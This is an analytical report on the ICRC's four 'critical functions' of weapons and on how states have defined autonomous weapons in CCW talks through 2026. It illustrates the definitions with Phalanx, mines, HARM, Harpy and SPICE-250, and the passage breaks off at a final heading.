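# The Critical Functions of Weapons (Acquiring, Tracking, Selecting and Attacking Targets) and the Loss of Human Control over the Use of Force

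## From detection to attack: the four functions and the claim made about them

The critical functions of a weapon are the steps by which it finds something to attack and then attacks it. In a statement to governments in Geneva on 13 May 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) named four: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The central issue with such weapons, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), is the potential absence of human control over the four functions, "and consequently over the use of force of any type".

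The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes the law governing conduct in war. It was speaking at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 UN treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately.

The list of functions goes back to a smaller meeting that the ICRC convened from 26 to 28 March. Government experts from 21 states attended, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India, along with 13 independent experts in fields such as robotics, law and ethics. The list came from a background paper that the ICRC had circulated beforehand, and the experts did not negotiate it. Participants used it because states had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

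In that paper, part of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the ICRC also explained why it looked at functions. People had been placing whole weapons on a scale from remote-controlled through automated to autonomous, but one machine can sit at several points on that scale at once. The armed drones of the time had automated systems for take-off, landing and navigation, while a remote operator chose the target and fired. The legal and moral questions were about choosing targets and firing, so the discussion excludes a drone whose operator does both, however automated the rest of it may be, and includes a fairly simple gun that aims and fires itself. Elsewhere in the same statement, the ICRC lists only "selecting and attacking" as the critical functions, and later official texts reword the list again.

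The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, performs all four functions. It defends against missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other weapons. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed them.

On published figures, a Phalanx relying on its own sensors would have about half a minute for everything from detecting a Houthi cruise missile to firing the last shot. The US Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2*, a training manual from 2000, lists the range of the gun's search radar as five nautical miles. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or roughly 305 metres a second. A missile at that speed covers a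 nautical mile in six seconds. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported that on 30 January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer shot down an anti-ship missile fired by Houthi forces after it had come within that distance of the ship.

### Acquisition and the target profile

Acquisition has two halves, detecting an object and recognising it as a possible target, and they fail in different ways.

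A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio energy and times the echo. Half the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, and the direction of the antenna when the echo is strongest gives the bearing. A missile's echo is mixed with reflections from waves, rain and land, and with the receiver's own electrical noise, so engineers set a level that a signal must exceed before the radar reports a detection. Lowering that level lets the radar detect fainter missiles but also makes it report more objects that are not there. A missile's speed helps distinguish it from its surroundings, because an object closing at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. With a two-centimetre wave, a missile like the one fired at Gravely shifts it by about 30 kilohertz, while a sea surface heaving at three metres a second shifts it by only 0.3 kilohertz. Phalanx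 uses a pulse radar that measures this shift.

Detection can also merge separate objects into one. According to the US Navy manual, a radar cannot distinguish two objects at the same range unless they are at least one beamwidth apart. A beam one degree wide is about 320 metres across at ten nautical miles, so two aircraft at that range flying closer together than this reach the next step as a single object.

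To recognize a target, the weapon's software compares each detected object with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing the weapon is to attack. The ICRC gives as examples the shape, the speed, or the infrared or radar signature of a military vehicle. The profile in Phalanx mostly describes motion. Official detail is scarce, as the ICRC found for defensive weapons in general, but according to public accounts the computer tests whether an object is coming nearer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. Phalanx does not read the coded radio replies that military aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly. It treats an object that passes the tests as a threat, although the tests measure speed and heading, not whether the object is hostile.

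In one Gulf War case, on 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse incoming Iraqi missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic target-acquisition mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

Real objects never fit a stored description exactly, so someone also has to set a match threshold, which is how close the fit must be. In Phalanx the threshold is a set of limits on speed and heading; in image-recognition software it is usually a minimum score. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real targets. No setting avoids both errors, and the number of false matches depends heavily on what else is around. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 of every 100 real targets and wrongly matches 5 of every 100 other objects. Over a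 stretch of sea with ten targets and ten other objects, about one match in twenty is wrong. In a town with ten targets and 990 other objects, the same weapon at the same threshold makes about 50 wrong matches and nine or ten right ones, so about five matches in six are wrong.

This arithmetic largely explains where militaries have been willing to use such weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that they are now used mainly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and warns that these limits are loosening. According to the ICRC's (2014) summary of the March 2014 meeting, one speaker said that a developer could already build a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets if its user would accept a high rate of failures and accidents.

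### Holding a track

A radar produces separate detections with each sweep, and nothing in the signal marks two of them as the same object. To link them, tracking software uses the object's last known position and speed to predict where it should be at the next sweep, draws a window around that point, and assigns whatever detection falls inside to the track.

When two objects cross, both detections may fall inside both windows, and the software can assign each detection to the wrong track. When an object disappears behind a wave or a hill, the software continues the track from prediction alone, and the window must widen as the uncertainty grows. The software may then attach the track to a different object that appears inside the window. The operator's screen may not show either error, because the symbol keeps moving.

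Tracking matters even though it looks like the most mechanical of the four functions, because a person's check on an object is useful later only if the weapon is still following that object. If the track jumps to another object, the weapon applies the earlier identification to the wrong one.

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft with its Phalanx gun while firing at a practice target that the aircraft was towing on a cable. The gun had either locked on to the A-6 from the start or acquired the towed target and then followed the cable up to the plane. Both crew members ejected safely. Although the gun had tracked the wrong object, the investigators blamed the gunnery officer, who had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement zone.

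### Choosing a target and firing

Selecting means choosing between alternatives. As the international lawyer Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it requires several candidates, a criterion for comparing them and a decision in favour of one. A defensive gun facing several missiles might rank them by time to impact, which is range divided by closing speed. A missile four kilometres away, closing at 305 metres a second, is 13 seconds from impact. Another, six kilometres away and closing at twice the speed of sound, is about nine seconds from impact, so the gun should engage it first even though it is farther away. The typical error at this step is to rank the targets in the wrong order, so that the gun spends its few seconds on a decoy or a lesser threat while the dangerous missile approaches.

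When there is only one missile in the sky, there is nothing to rank, and selection means only recognizing an object that matches the profile. This makes it hard to say where in the sequence Phalanx selects. The US Navy manual divides the engagement of a target into six operations (detection, acquisition and tracking, prediction, positioning of the gun or launcher, guidance of missiles, and evaluation), none of which is called selection. An older official description, the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, puts threat evaluation before acquisition and tracking. The computer drops outbound objects early, which is already a form of selection. The ICRC's four terms are best read as tasks that a person or machine has to do, in an order that differs between weapons.

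People also narrow the choice of targets in advance. The ICRC reported that the 2012 US policy barred defensive weapons of this class from selecting human beings as targets, though they could attack aircraft and small boats with people aboard.

The last function is the release of force. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second at aircraft and missiles, emptying a full magazine of 1,550 in about twenty seconds. The rounds leave the barrel at roughly 1,100 metres a second. If a missile is one nautical mile away and flying straight at the gun when a round is fired, the round reaches it after 1.3 seconds, ignoring air resistance. The missile has come 400 metres closer by then, so the computer has to aim at a predicted position. The radar also follows the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim by comparing them with the target. An error in the prediction makes the rounds miss, while an error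 in an earlier step can make them hit the wrong object, and they can't be recalled once fired.

A setting determines whether the computer program or the operator gives the final permission to fire. In automatic mode, according to the US Navy manual, the program determines which object is the threat and engages it. In manual mode, the program identifies the threat and displays a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires. An override lets the operator break off an engagement. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, says the current version also has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. The operator's role can therefore vary greatly with the same gun. Whether an override is of much use in six seconds is a question about supervision that needs separate treatment.

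After the weapon hits the right target, its program must still determine whether to stop firing. On 13 October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a practice drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun classified it as a continuing threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. Leaving the gun inactive can also be dangerous. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 people. The ship's Phalanx was on standby because the crew expected no attack.

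### The longer process around the weapon

In most military operations, choosing a target takes far longer than half a minute and involves far more people. NATO organises the choice through a joint targeting cycle, which Sari describes in detail. When planners know about targets in advance, the cycle is called deliberate targeting. Member governments, meeting as the North Atlantic Council, first decide which kinds of target the military may consider. Intelligence staff then find and describe particular objects or people and put those that meet a set standard on a candidate target list.

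Reviewers then validate each candidate by checking whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. Each target then goes on the joint target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff rank the validated targets by the commander's aims, consider which weapons would suit, and assess the expected harm to civilians. Approved targets enter the joint prioritised target list, which goes to the units that will carry out the attacks. Before they engage, those units must obtain positive identification, which means establishing by sight, electronic sensors or other means that the object in front of them is the validated target.

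Putting a target on one of the earlier lists is not yet a decision to use violence against it. NATO counts as a target anything or anyone that its forces might affect by lethal or non-lethal means, including by influencing people's attitudes. The United States defines "target" more narrowly, so it recorded a reservation in *AJP-3.9*, the NATO doctrine that governs the cycle.

Some targets appear too late for all this. A missile launcher may drive out of a shed, or a known commander may turn up somewhere unexpected. For such cases NATO uses dynamic targeting, which compresses the work into seven steps. They line up roughly with the ICRC's functions and with what Phalanx does:

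| Step | What it involves | Nearest ICRC function | Counterpart in Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting a possible target | Acquiring | Radar search |
| Fix | Establishing where and what it is | Acquiring | Matching to the profile |
| Track | Keeping it under observation | Tracking | Radar lock |
| Target | Deciding whether to attack, and with what | Selecting | Threat evaluation |
| Engage | Applying force | Attacking | Firing |
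| Exploit | Using the result, for example to gather intelligence | None | None |
| Assess | Judging the effect | None | Kill assessment |

Even allies draw the boundaries differently. In a reservation to the previous edition of the doctrine, NATO (2016), Italy insisted that forces obtain positive identification during the "fix" step of dynamic targeting, before tracking begins.

The comparison works least well in the "target" row. At that point in the NATO sequence, people are supposed to apply legal and operational criteria to the particular object they have found, but Phalanx in automatic mode applies only its stored tests of motion. It also doesn't make a positive identification in NATO's sense, since no reviewer has validated this missile and the gun can compare it only with a category. NATO does not require more in such a case, because its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*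 (2021) excludes close combat from its scope and does not limit self-defence. People make most of their decisions about a Phalanx engagement outside the half-minute, when they write the profile, set the speed limits, and judge on board that the waters that day call for automatic mode.

Sari concludes from the targeting cycle that selection is never wholly automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. On this view, armed forces select targets by gradually narrowing a pool of candidates, and an autonomous weapon performs only the last stage, finding individual members of a category that people chose earlier. That seems right as a description of the process, but it does not settle how much the last stage matters. In that stage, the weapon applies a category such as "fast object approaching the ship" to a particular object, which may be an aircraft with two people in it.

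### Three claims in one sentence

The ICRC's sentence of May 2014 makes three claims that need separate testing, because evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The claim assumes that these four functions of a weapon are critical and the rest are not. Testing this assumption means asking whether the four can be told apart in real weapons and whether they are the right four. Phalanx gives reason to doubt both. Its selecting is hard to separate from its acquiring, and the fatal burst in 1989 followed from a faulty assessment that the drone was still a threat, though assessing threats is not one of the four functions.

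The ICRC also wrote of a "potential" absence of human control over these functions. Because the claim is only about potential, a well-supervised gun does not refute it, and a single realistic use in which nobody controls the choice of target would be enough to confirm it. Whether a use qualifies depends on what control means. For example, the operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode has a few seconds to override it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to control.

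The boldest claim is the inference marked by "consequently", that if people lose control over the functions, they also lose control over the use of force. A captain might switch Phalanx to automatic when missiles threaten and the sea around is empty, then switch it back when friendly aircraft approach. The captain performs none of the four functions but still largely decides what the gun can hit. If that counts as control over the use of force, the inference does not hold for every weapon, and its defenders have to explain why it holds for some.

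## Which functions count as critical: the competing definitions

A modern weapon automates many tasks besides targeting. It may steer itself, manage its sensors and radio links, and check its parts for faults, but none of these tasks determines who or what it will hit. The word "critical" separates the automated tasks that raise legal or moral concern from the rest. Sari quotes Switzerland's 2018 explanation: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

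That leaves open which feature of a task makes it critical. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), proposes relevance to the law of armed conflict, the rules on conduct in war. She wants a definition of autonomous weapons to follow existing weapons treaties, such as those on blinding lasers and chemical weapons, which focus only on the features that make a breach of the law likely. On this view, a function is critical if handing it to a machine creates a substantial likelihood of a breach, which includes attacking but not refuelling.

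Hayir prefers this approach to sorting weapons by whether a person is "in the loop" because, as the ICRC had noted, several labels can apply to the same machine. She also rejects sorting them by how sophisticated their software is. Writers disagree about whether to call a landmine automatic or automated, but the choice makes no legal difference.

### Applying the test to the four functions

Hayir's test does not clearly yield the four functions that the ICRC named in 2014, and attacking fits it least obviously. Armies have long fired missiles that steer themselves to a target picked by a person, and many states do not regard these as autonomous weapons. Applying force without a person involved in the final seconds causes little concern unless the machine has also chosen the target.

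It is also doubtful whether detection counts as a critical function. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, that machines could detect targets without raising the problems that selection might. Tracking counts only indirectly, by keeping an earlier identification matched to the right object.

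The test also covers tasks that are not on the list. Estimating how many civilians a strike would kill bears directly on the rule against disproportionate attacks. Sari classes that estimate as a genuine decision, but about an attack's effects rather than its target. Judging whether to keep firing after a hit also meets the test, as the death aboard USS Iwo Jima in 1989 showed.

The term "critical" fits a combination of tasks better than it fits any one of them. People worry about a machine that both selects a target and attacks it. The words joining the functions therefore mattered as much as the functions themselves once states began drafting a definition.

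### The wording from 2014 to 2026

The ICRC's list of critical functions varies in the record that Sari assembles, although Hayir describes the ICRC as having always named the same four. In April 2015 the ICRC reduced the list to two verbs, "select" and "attack". Selecting covered searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it, while attacking covered intercepting, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. Four days later, in its closing statement to the same meeting, the ICRC listed "identifying, selecting, and attacking".

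The expert group, which decides by consensus, agreed on its first conclusion on the point in 2019. In 2024 its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible international instrument, and revised it between rounds of talks.

| Date | Text | Functions named |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | ICRC | Acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking |
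| April 2015 | ICRC | Select (including detect, identify and track) and attack |
| 2019 | Expert group's conclusion | Identification, selection or engagement |
| 28 August 2024 | Rolling text | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| 8 November 2024 | Rolling text | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text | Select and engage |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Identify, select, and engage |
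| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text | Identify, select, and engage |

The phrase about supporting these tasks could have covered decision-support software, which proposes targets to people but applies no force. The phrase lasted less than three months. In May 2025 the Chair removed "identify" because a weapon normally has to identify a target before it can select it. Many delegations liked the shorter wording. Others argued that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from weapons outside the group's remit. By December, "identify" was back in the text.

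The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group calls a "characterization" because states may still change it. Before the group adopted the report without a vote that evening, the Chair put several understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also spoke of objects that a system determines "to identify, select and engage", the same three verbs as in June. Nigeria, an observer, had endorsed the paragraph in those terms, according to United Nations transcripts.

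The Convention's Review Conference in November did not turn this into law, so the three verbs remain a non-binding working definition. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes this phrase as having no clear content or settled legal status.

### National definitions

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last revised in 2023. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, after activation, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", but the new wording changes the meaning little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

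The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons as those "intended to only engage" targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. That wording could include a weapon that is able to choose its own targets but whose makers do not intend it to, whereas the expert group based its definition on what a weapon can do. American officials have also used a longer list. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes a US paper of March 2018 on "identification, tracking, selection, and engagement", which nearly matches the ICRC's four functions. The US paper presented automating these functions as a humanitarian benefit.

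British doctrine in 2017 defined autonomous weapons far more narrowly, requiring them to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", as Hayir reports. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that Phalanx detects objects using parameters set by a person but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. Such a definition excludes a gun that can fire on an aircraft without being ordered to. By 2023 the United Kingdom had moved towards defining these weapons by their functions. With the United States and five other states, it sponsored draft articles on systems that can identify, select and engage targets.

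China's People's Liberation Army has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses artificial intelligence to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". The verbs resemble tracking, identifying and attacking, with no separate word for selection. Because the definition also requires artificial intelligence, a gun running on simple fixed rules might fall outside it even if it performed every function the ICRC was worried about.

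In a 2018 paper quoted by Hayir, Russia argued that universal parameters for "so-called 'critical functions'" could hardly give practical results, and doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how much human control is significant. Hayir concedes that a list of functions does not settle the degree of control. She is right, because the list shows which functions to check for human involvement but not how much involvement they require. That does not make the list useless, and Russia later joined the consensus on a text built around one.

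### What "and" and "or" let through

Three functions, each performed by a person or by a machine, make eight possible arrangements. If a definition joins the functions with "and", it covers only the one in which the machine performs all three. If it joins them with "or", it covers seven, everything except a weapon whose user does all the work. The compromise of November 2024, "identify and/or select, and engage", covers three. These are the arrangements that states argued about:

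| Tasks the machine performs | "And" | "And/or" compromise | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies, selects and engages | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Identifies and engages; a person selects | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Selects and engages; a person identifies | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Engages only | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Identifies only | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

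A missile that homes in on a target its operator has chosen belongs in the "engages only" row. Read strictly, "or" makes that missile an autonomous weapon. The same reading covers a weapon that only recognises targets by itself and leaves the rest to its crew. On its face, the 2019 conclusion made engagement optional, although Sari writes that no formulation put before the group ever did.

Joining the functions with "and" has the opposite fault, because a weapon falls outside the definition if a person performs just one of them. Suppose software finds a target and proposes it, an operator clicks to accept within a second or two, and the weapon fires. If selecting means giving final approval, the operator has selected the target, so the weapon is not autonomous, however little the operator looked at. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation raised a parallel case in which people only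 identify targets while the system selects and engages them.

The Chair's summary of the first session of 2025 attributed the split to supporters of a broad definition fearing loopholes and supporters of a narrow one fearing that a broad definition would restrict weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. The narrow camp cited the 2019 conclusion as precedent for "and", although that conclusion uses "or". States' draft articles of 2023 are also inconsistent, using "and" in the preamble and "or" in article 2.

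### Three senses of "identify"

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* noted that the delegations arguing over whether to restore "identify" at the September 2025 session did not all mean the same thing by it. The Chair responded with a short paper that separated three senses. These are easiest to tell apart with an example, such as a commander who sends a weapon into a valley to destroy tanks of a certain type.

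In one sense, identification happens during development, when engineers store a description of a type of tank. In a second, broad sense, it is whatever the weapon does after activation to establish what an object is. This may mean judging an unfamiliar vehicle to be a lawful target, matching a vehicle to the stored description, or recognising a particular tank that the commander had in mind. The third and narrowest sense includes only the last of these tasks.

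These senses produce very different definitions when combined with "and". If identification is the engineers' work, a person always performs it and no weapon can qualify. If it means only recognizing an intended tank, a weapon that searches the valley for any tank of the right type identifies nothing, because nobody intended a particular one. The definition would then exclude the kind of weapon that prompted the debate. Only the broad sense includes such a weapon, because it covers matching objects to a target profile.

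Sari finds five senses of "identify" in the group's records, including simple detection by a sensor and the legal judgement that an object is a military objective. In March 2026 some delegations welcomed the word's return because its legal sense seemed to tie the definition to the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets. But a weapon that compares heat signatures makes no legal judgement, so on their reading it might not identify anything.

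The ICRC had proposed a remedy in September 2025, when it defined identification separately, having usually treated it as part of selection. Under its definition, a weapon identifies a person or object when it searches its surroundings for possible targets and finds that the person or object fits a preset profile. The December draft restored the verb "identify" but left out the definition.

### Clause 1A and the specific target

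The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, adds a clause in place of a definition. Under clause 1A, a weapon is not excluded from the definition of LAWS merely because a human operator sets its target parameters. This rules out the argument that the engineers have already identified the targets.

At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the definition could now cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which worried states with large stocks of guided weapons. The Chair added a second sentence to the definition during that session and reworded it by June. A weapon falls outside the definition when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Naming all these people matters because a commander who picks a target may never operate the weapon.

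The phrase "group of targets" could have made the rule meaningless, because all the tanks in a valley are arguably a group. In September the Chair recorded a narrower understanding of the phrase, which by then read "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, it means a grouping that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system decides what to engage. A commander who sees twelve vehicles on a road and sends a weapon against that column has therefore determined the targets, but ordering the weapon to find tanks in the valley would not meet the definition.

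The column is still a harder case than it looks, because an ambulance could join it before the weapon arrives, and the weapon would then have to determine which vehicles belong to the formation. The Chair's explanation does not cover cases where the commander chooses the group but the weapon determines which vehicles are in it.

The two parts of the definition also apply different tests, since the main sentence depends on what a weapon can do and the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. Phalanx can choose its own target whichever mode the crew has set. If the crew picks out one missile and orders the gun to fire at it, the exclusion seems to apply, but it stops applying if the crew switches to automatic mode a minute later. The Chair wanted states to read the sentences together, which is sensible, because the legal worry arises when someone uses the weapon. But under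 that reading, a government cannot simply list the autonomous weapons in its arsenal.

### Whether the division of labour should carry the definition

Sari thinks the three verbs were a mistake. He argues that identification, like selection, is never wholly automatic, because people perform part of each before anyone activates a weapon. He would return to "select and engage", understand "select" to include identification, and base the definition on which targeting tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the weapon.

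Sari's best argument is that arrangements in which "and" and "and/or" would give different results hardly exist in practice. If a machine identifies and engages targets but people select every one, then people have picked the targets in advance and clause 1A excludes the weapon. If people identify and the machine selects, people do all the looking and describing, and the machine only approves. If it approves by fixed rules, it is in effect striking targets that people have already singled out. Sari adds that some tasks are neither identifying nor selecting. Checking the quality of intelligence, for example, doesn't produce new information about a target or choose one.

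The claim that people always do part of the selecting is weaker support than it seems. Somebody always chooses the category of target, but people set the conditions for automated systems generally. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating even though a householder chooses the temperature at which it does so.

Sari also argues, on practical grounds, that a deployed weapon lacks the computing power and intelligence data to run the whole process. This argument depends on current technology and is hard to reconcile with his own reading of the drafts, under which the functions of one autonomous weapon may be spread over several linked components. A small munition and the target-finding software it connects to at a headquarters could count as a single system, which would not be limited to the munition's own computing power. Sari can reply that no existing system automates the whole process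 even at headquarters, where software still handles separate tasks. That is a reason to doubt that fully automated selection exists now, but it is a weak basis for a definition that has to remain valid as technology changes.

Folding everything into "select" also brings back the "and" or "or" problem, because it leaves unclear whether a weapon must perform all of selection or only part of it. On Sari's own account, no weapon performs all of it by itself, but if any part is enough, a missile that uses its sensor to find the chosen target may qualify. Sari avoids both results by relying on clause 1A, which makes the definition depend on who determines the specific target. His division of labour works as a definition because it gives that task more weight than the others, which seems right and is close to what worried the ICRC in 2014.

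His belief that the inclusive wording would solve the problem of nominal approval is less convincing. Someone who accepts a machine's proposal after a glance has, at least formally, determined the specific target. Whether that is enough depends on what control requires, which the definition's choice of verb cannot settle.

### Choices made before activation

Every version of the list can also seem to start too late. The people who build the target profile, gather the example images and set the match threshold strongly influence what the weapon will hit, but no version counts these tasks as critical functions. Yasmin Afina, in a 2024 thesis that Sari cites, objects more broadly that the focus on lethal autonomous weapons neglects other military uses of AI that raise as many legal questions about targeting.

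The usual reply is that the list was meant to cover only tasks that cause concern when no person performs them, not everything important in targeting. People do build profiles, so a bad profile is a human mistake that lawyers and engineers can look for before anyone uses the weapon. Clause 1A similarly treats setting parameters as something people do without making the weapon less autonomous.

The reply works for a profile that a person can read and change, like the speed limits in Phalanx. It is weaker when software learns the profile from data. Engineers choose the examples, but the software derives the distinguishing features, and Hayir points out that the calculations may be too complex for anyone to follow. The reply fails for a weapon that revises its own profile in the field, because the machine then does the engineers' part as well. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 separately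 asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person's involvement, including through real-time machine learning.

The reply also assumes that other rules will govern the design stage. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text of September 2026 no longer refers to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. States can still review a profile before they use it, but the agreed text gives them less reason to review it during development.

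## Where real weapons fall: mines, homing missiles, loitering munitions and drones

A definition based on functions has to apply to actual weapons. Applying it to each one means asking who chooses the particular person or object it hits, and when people can no longer affect that choice.

### Mines

A soldier who lays a landmine chooses its type and location, arms it and leaves. Amended Protocol II, the part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that restricts mines, defines a mine as a munition designed to explode when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. Nobody selects the particular person who later sets it off.

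The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. Its definition does not require artificial intelligence, and weight is one of the things a weapon's sensors may measure to trigger a strike. Sari disagrees, arguing that a mine typically applies no criteria for telling things apart and does not choose between candidates, so it reacts without selecting a target.

Sari's argument is convincing for a small mine that any footstep will set off. It is less convincing for an anti-vehicle mine whose fuse is triggered by a truck but not by a person on foot, because a minimum weight is a crude target profile. The lack of a choice between candidates doesn't settle the matter either, since Phalanx has only one candidate when a single missile approaches. Sari's contrast between mines and weapons that go out and search is more convincing. However, the ICRC's *Views of the International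 Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) describes encapsulated torpedoes, which stay in one place underwater for long periods and can then attack autonomously. They wait like mines, but launch a torpedo instead of exploding where they lie.

The expert group's definition does not clearly settle whether it covers mines. Clause 1A excludes a weapon only when people have determined the specific target, which no minelayer does, so the answer depends on whether a fuse "identifies" and "selects". In practice states have left mines aside. As Sari reports, the United States explained in 2025 that the group had not focused on them because Amended Protocol II already covers them. That is a good reason not to regulate mines twice, but it does not show that they work differently from the weapons the group did focus on. The ICRC still considers mines because armies have used them with far fewer restrictions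 than other autonomous weapons, and the resulting harm led states to restrict them and then to ban anti-personnel mines.

### One chosen radar, or any radar that matches

The American AGM-88 missile, known as HARM, attacks air-defence radars by following their transmissions. In the simplest case, an operator identifies and selects a particular radar before firing, and the missile only tracks and hits it. The operator's part ends at launch, as the minelayer's ends at arming, but by then the operator has chosen the specific target. The ICRC accordingly holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and clause 1A leads to the same result. Some guided weapons cannot select targets at all, because they only fly to coordinates that someone entered beforehand.

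The case is harder when the missile locks on only after launch, because the operator fires before the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, has found a target. According to a US paper that Sari quotes, operators generally do this when they expect the weapon to find the target they intend to strike. Their selection therefore rests on a prediction. If only one radar is within the seeker's range, the operator has in effect chosen the target. But if a second radar of the same type is transmitting nearby, the seeker may follow either signal, whatever the operator intended. The missile begins to select targets itself if the crew widens the release settings, as Sari says it can, to let the seeker lock on to any target of a given class within a search area.

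The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is designed to find and attack radars without a person confirming the target. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals, set how close a match must be, and mark out the area to search. The Harpy flies there and compares each transmission it picks up with the library. When one matches, it dives on the transmitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar switches off before impact.

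The Harpy's users don't need to know where any radar is when they launch it. The journalist Kelsey Atherton, whom Sari quotes, contrasts HARM's short flight with the Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. The last human decision may therefore come hours before the strike, and the weapon may hit a radar that its users did not know existed. Because the Harpy identifies, selects and engages targets, it is an autonomous weapon under every wording of the definition since 2014 that lists those functions.

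Sari nevertheless thinks the Harpy is given only a modest share of the targeting work. It confirms a target by the feature that defines the target category, a hostile radar signal, and strikes as soon as it finds a match, so it does not have to maintain an identification over time. The task is narrow, as he says, but a matching signal shows only what kind of transmitter is there, not who is near it. Where both sides use radars of the same design, as Russia and Ukraine have with Soviet-made air defences, it may not even show whose radar it is. The ICRC raised a similar concern in 2016 about weapons that "hunt" over wide areas, because the user can predict little about when and where they will strike. This problem can arise as easily with a simple weapon as with a sophisticated one.

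### The SPICE-250 and its user's policy

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, which announced in 2019 that it had added automatic target recognition. The description below is Rafael's own, as reported by Sari, and does not document how the bomb has performed in combat.

Before a strike, deep-learning software learns the characteristics of a type of target. During the flight, the pilot selects the target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. As the bomb nears the target area, it compares its camera images with what the software has learned, then homes in on its target, with or without human supervision. A bomb used this way belongs in the same category as a homing missile, because the pilot selects the target before release and the software only has to find it.

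Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find the object the pilot assigned. The company presented the automatic choice of a secondary target as a feature it might add later. If an air force bought that feature and allowed its use, a bomb that could not find its assigned launcher might attack another launcher of the same type two streets away. The pilot's part would still end at release, but no one would have determined that the second launcher should be the target. If the air force forbade substitute targets, the same bomb would stay outside the definition, at least under clause 1A.

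Sari uses the SPICE-250 as the model for a more demanding case, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among them. Nobody has documented such a use, and he offers it as an ideal type. The Harpy detects a radar signal, which is part of what makes an object a hostile radar, whereas image-recognition software relies on proxies, learned visual features that usually go with a military vehicle. The software's reliability depends on how closely those features correspond to military vehicles, and a farm machine with a similar outline could wrongly match the target profile. The weapon also has to follow a moving vehicle from recognition to impact, so it can make tracking errors that the Harpy largely avoids because it aims at a source that keeps transmitting.

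### Drones that finish the approach

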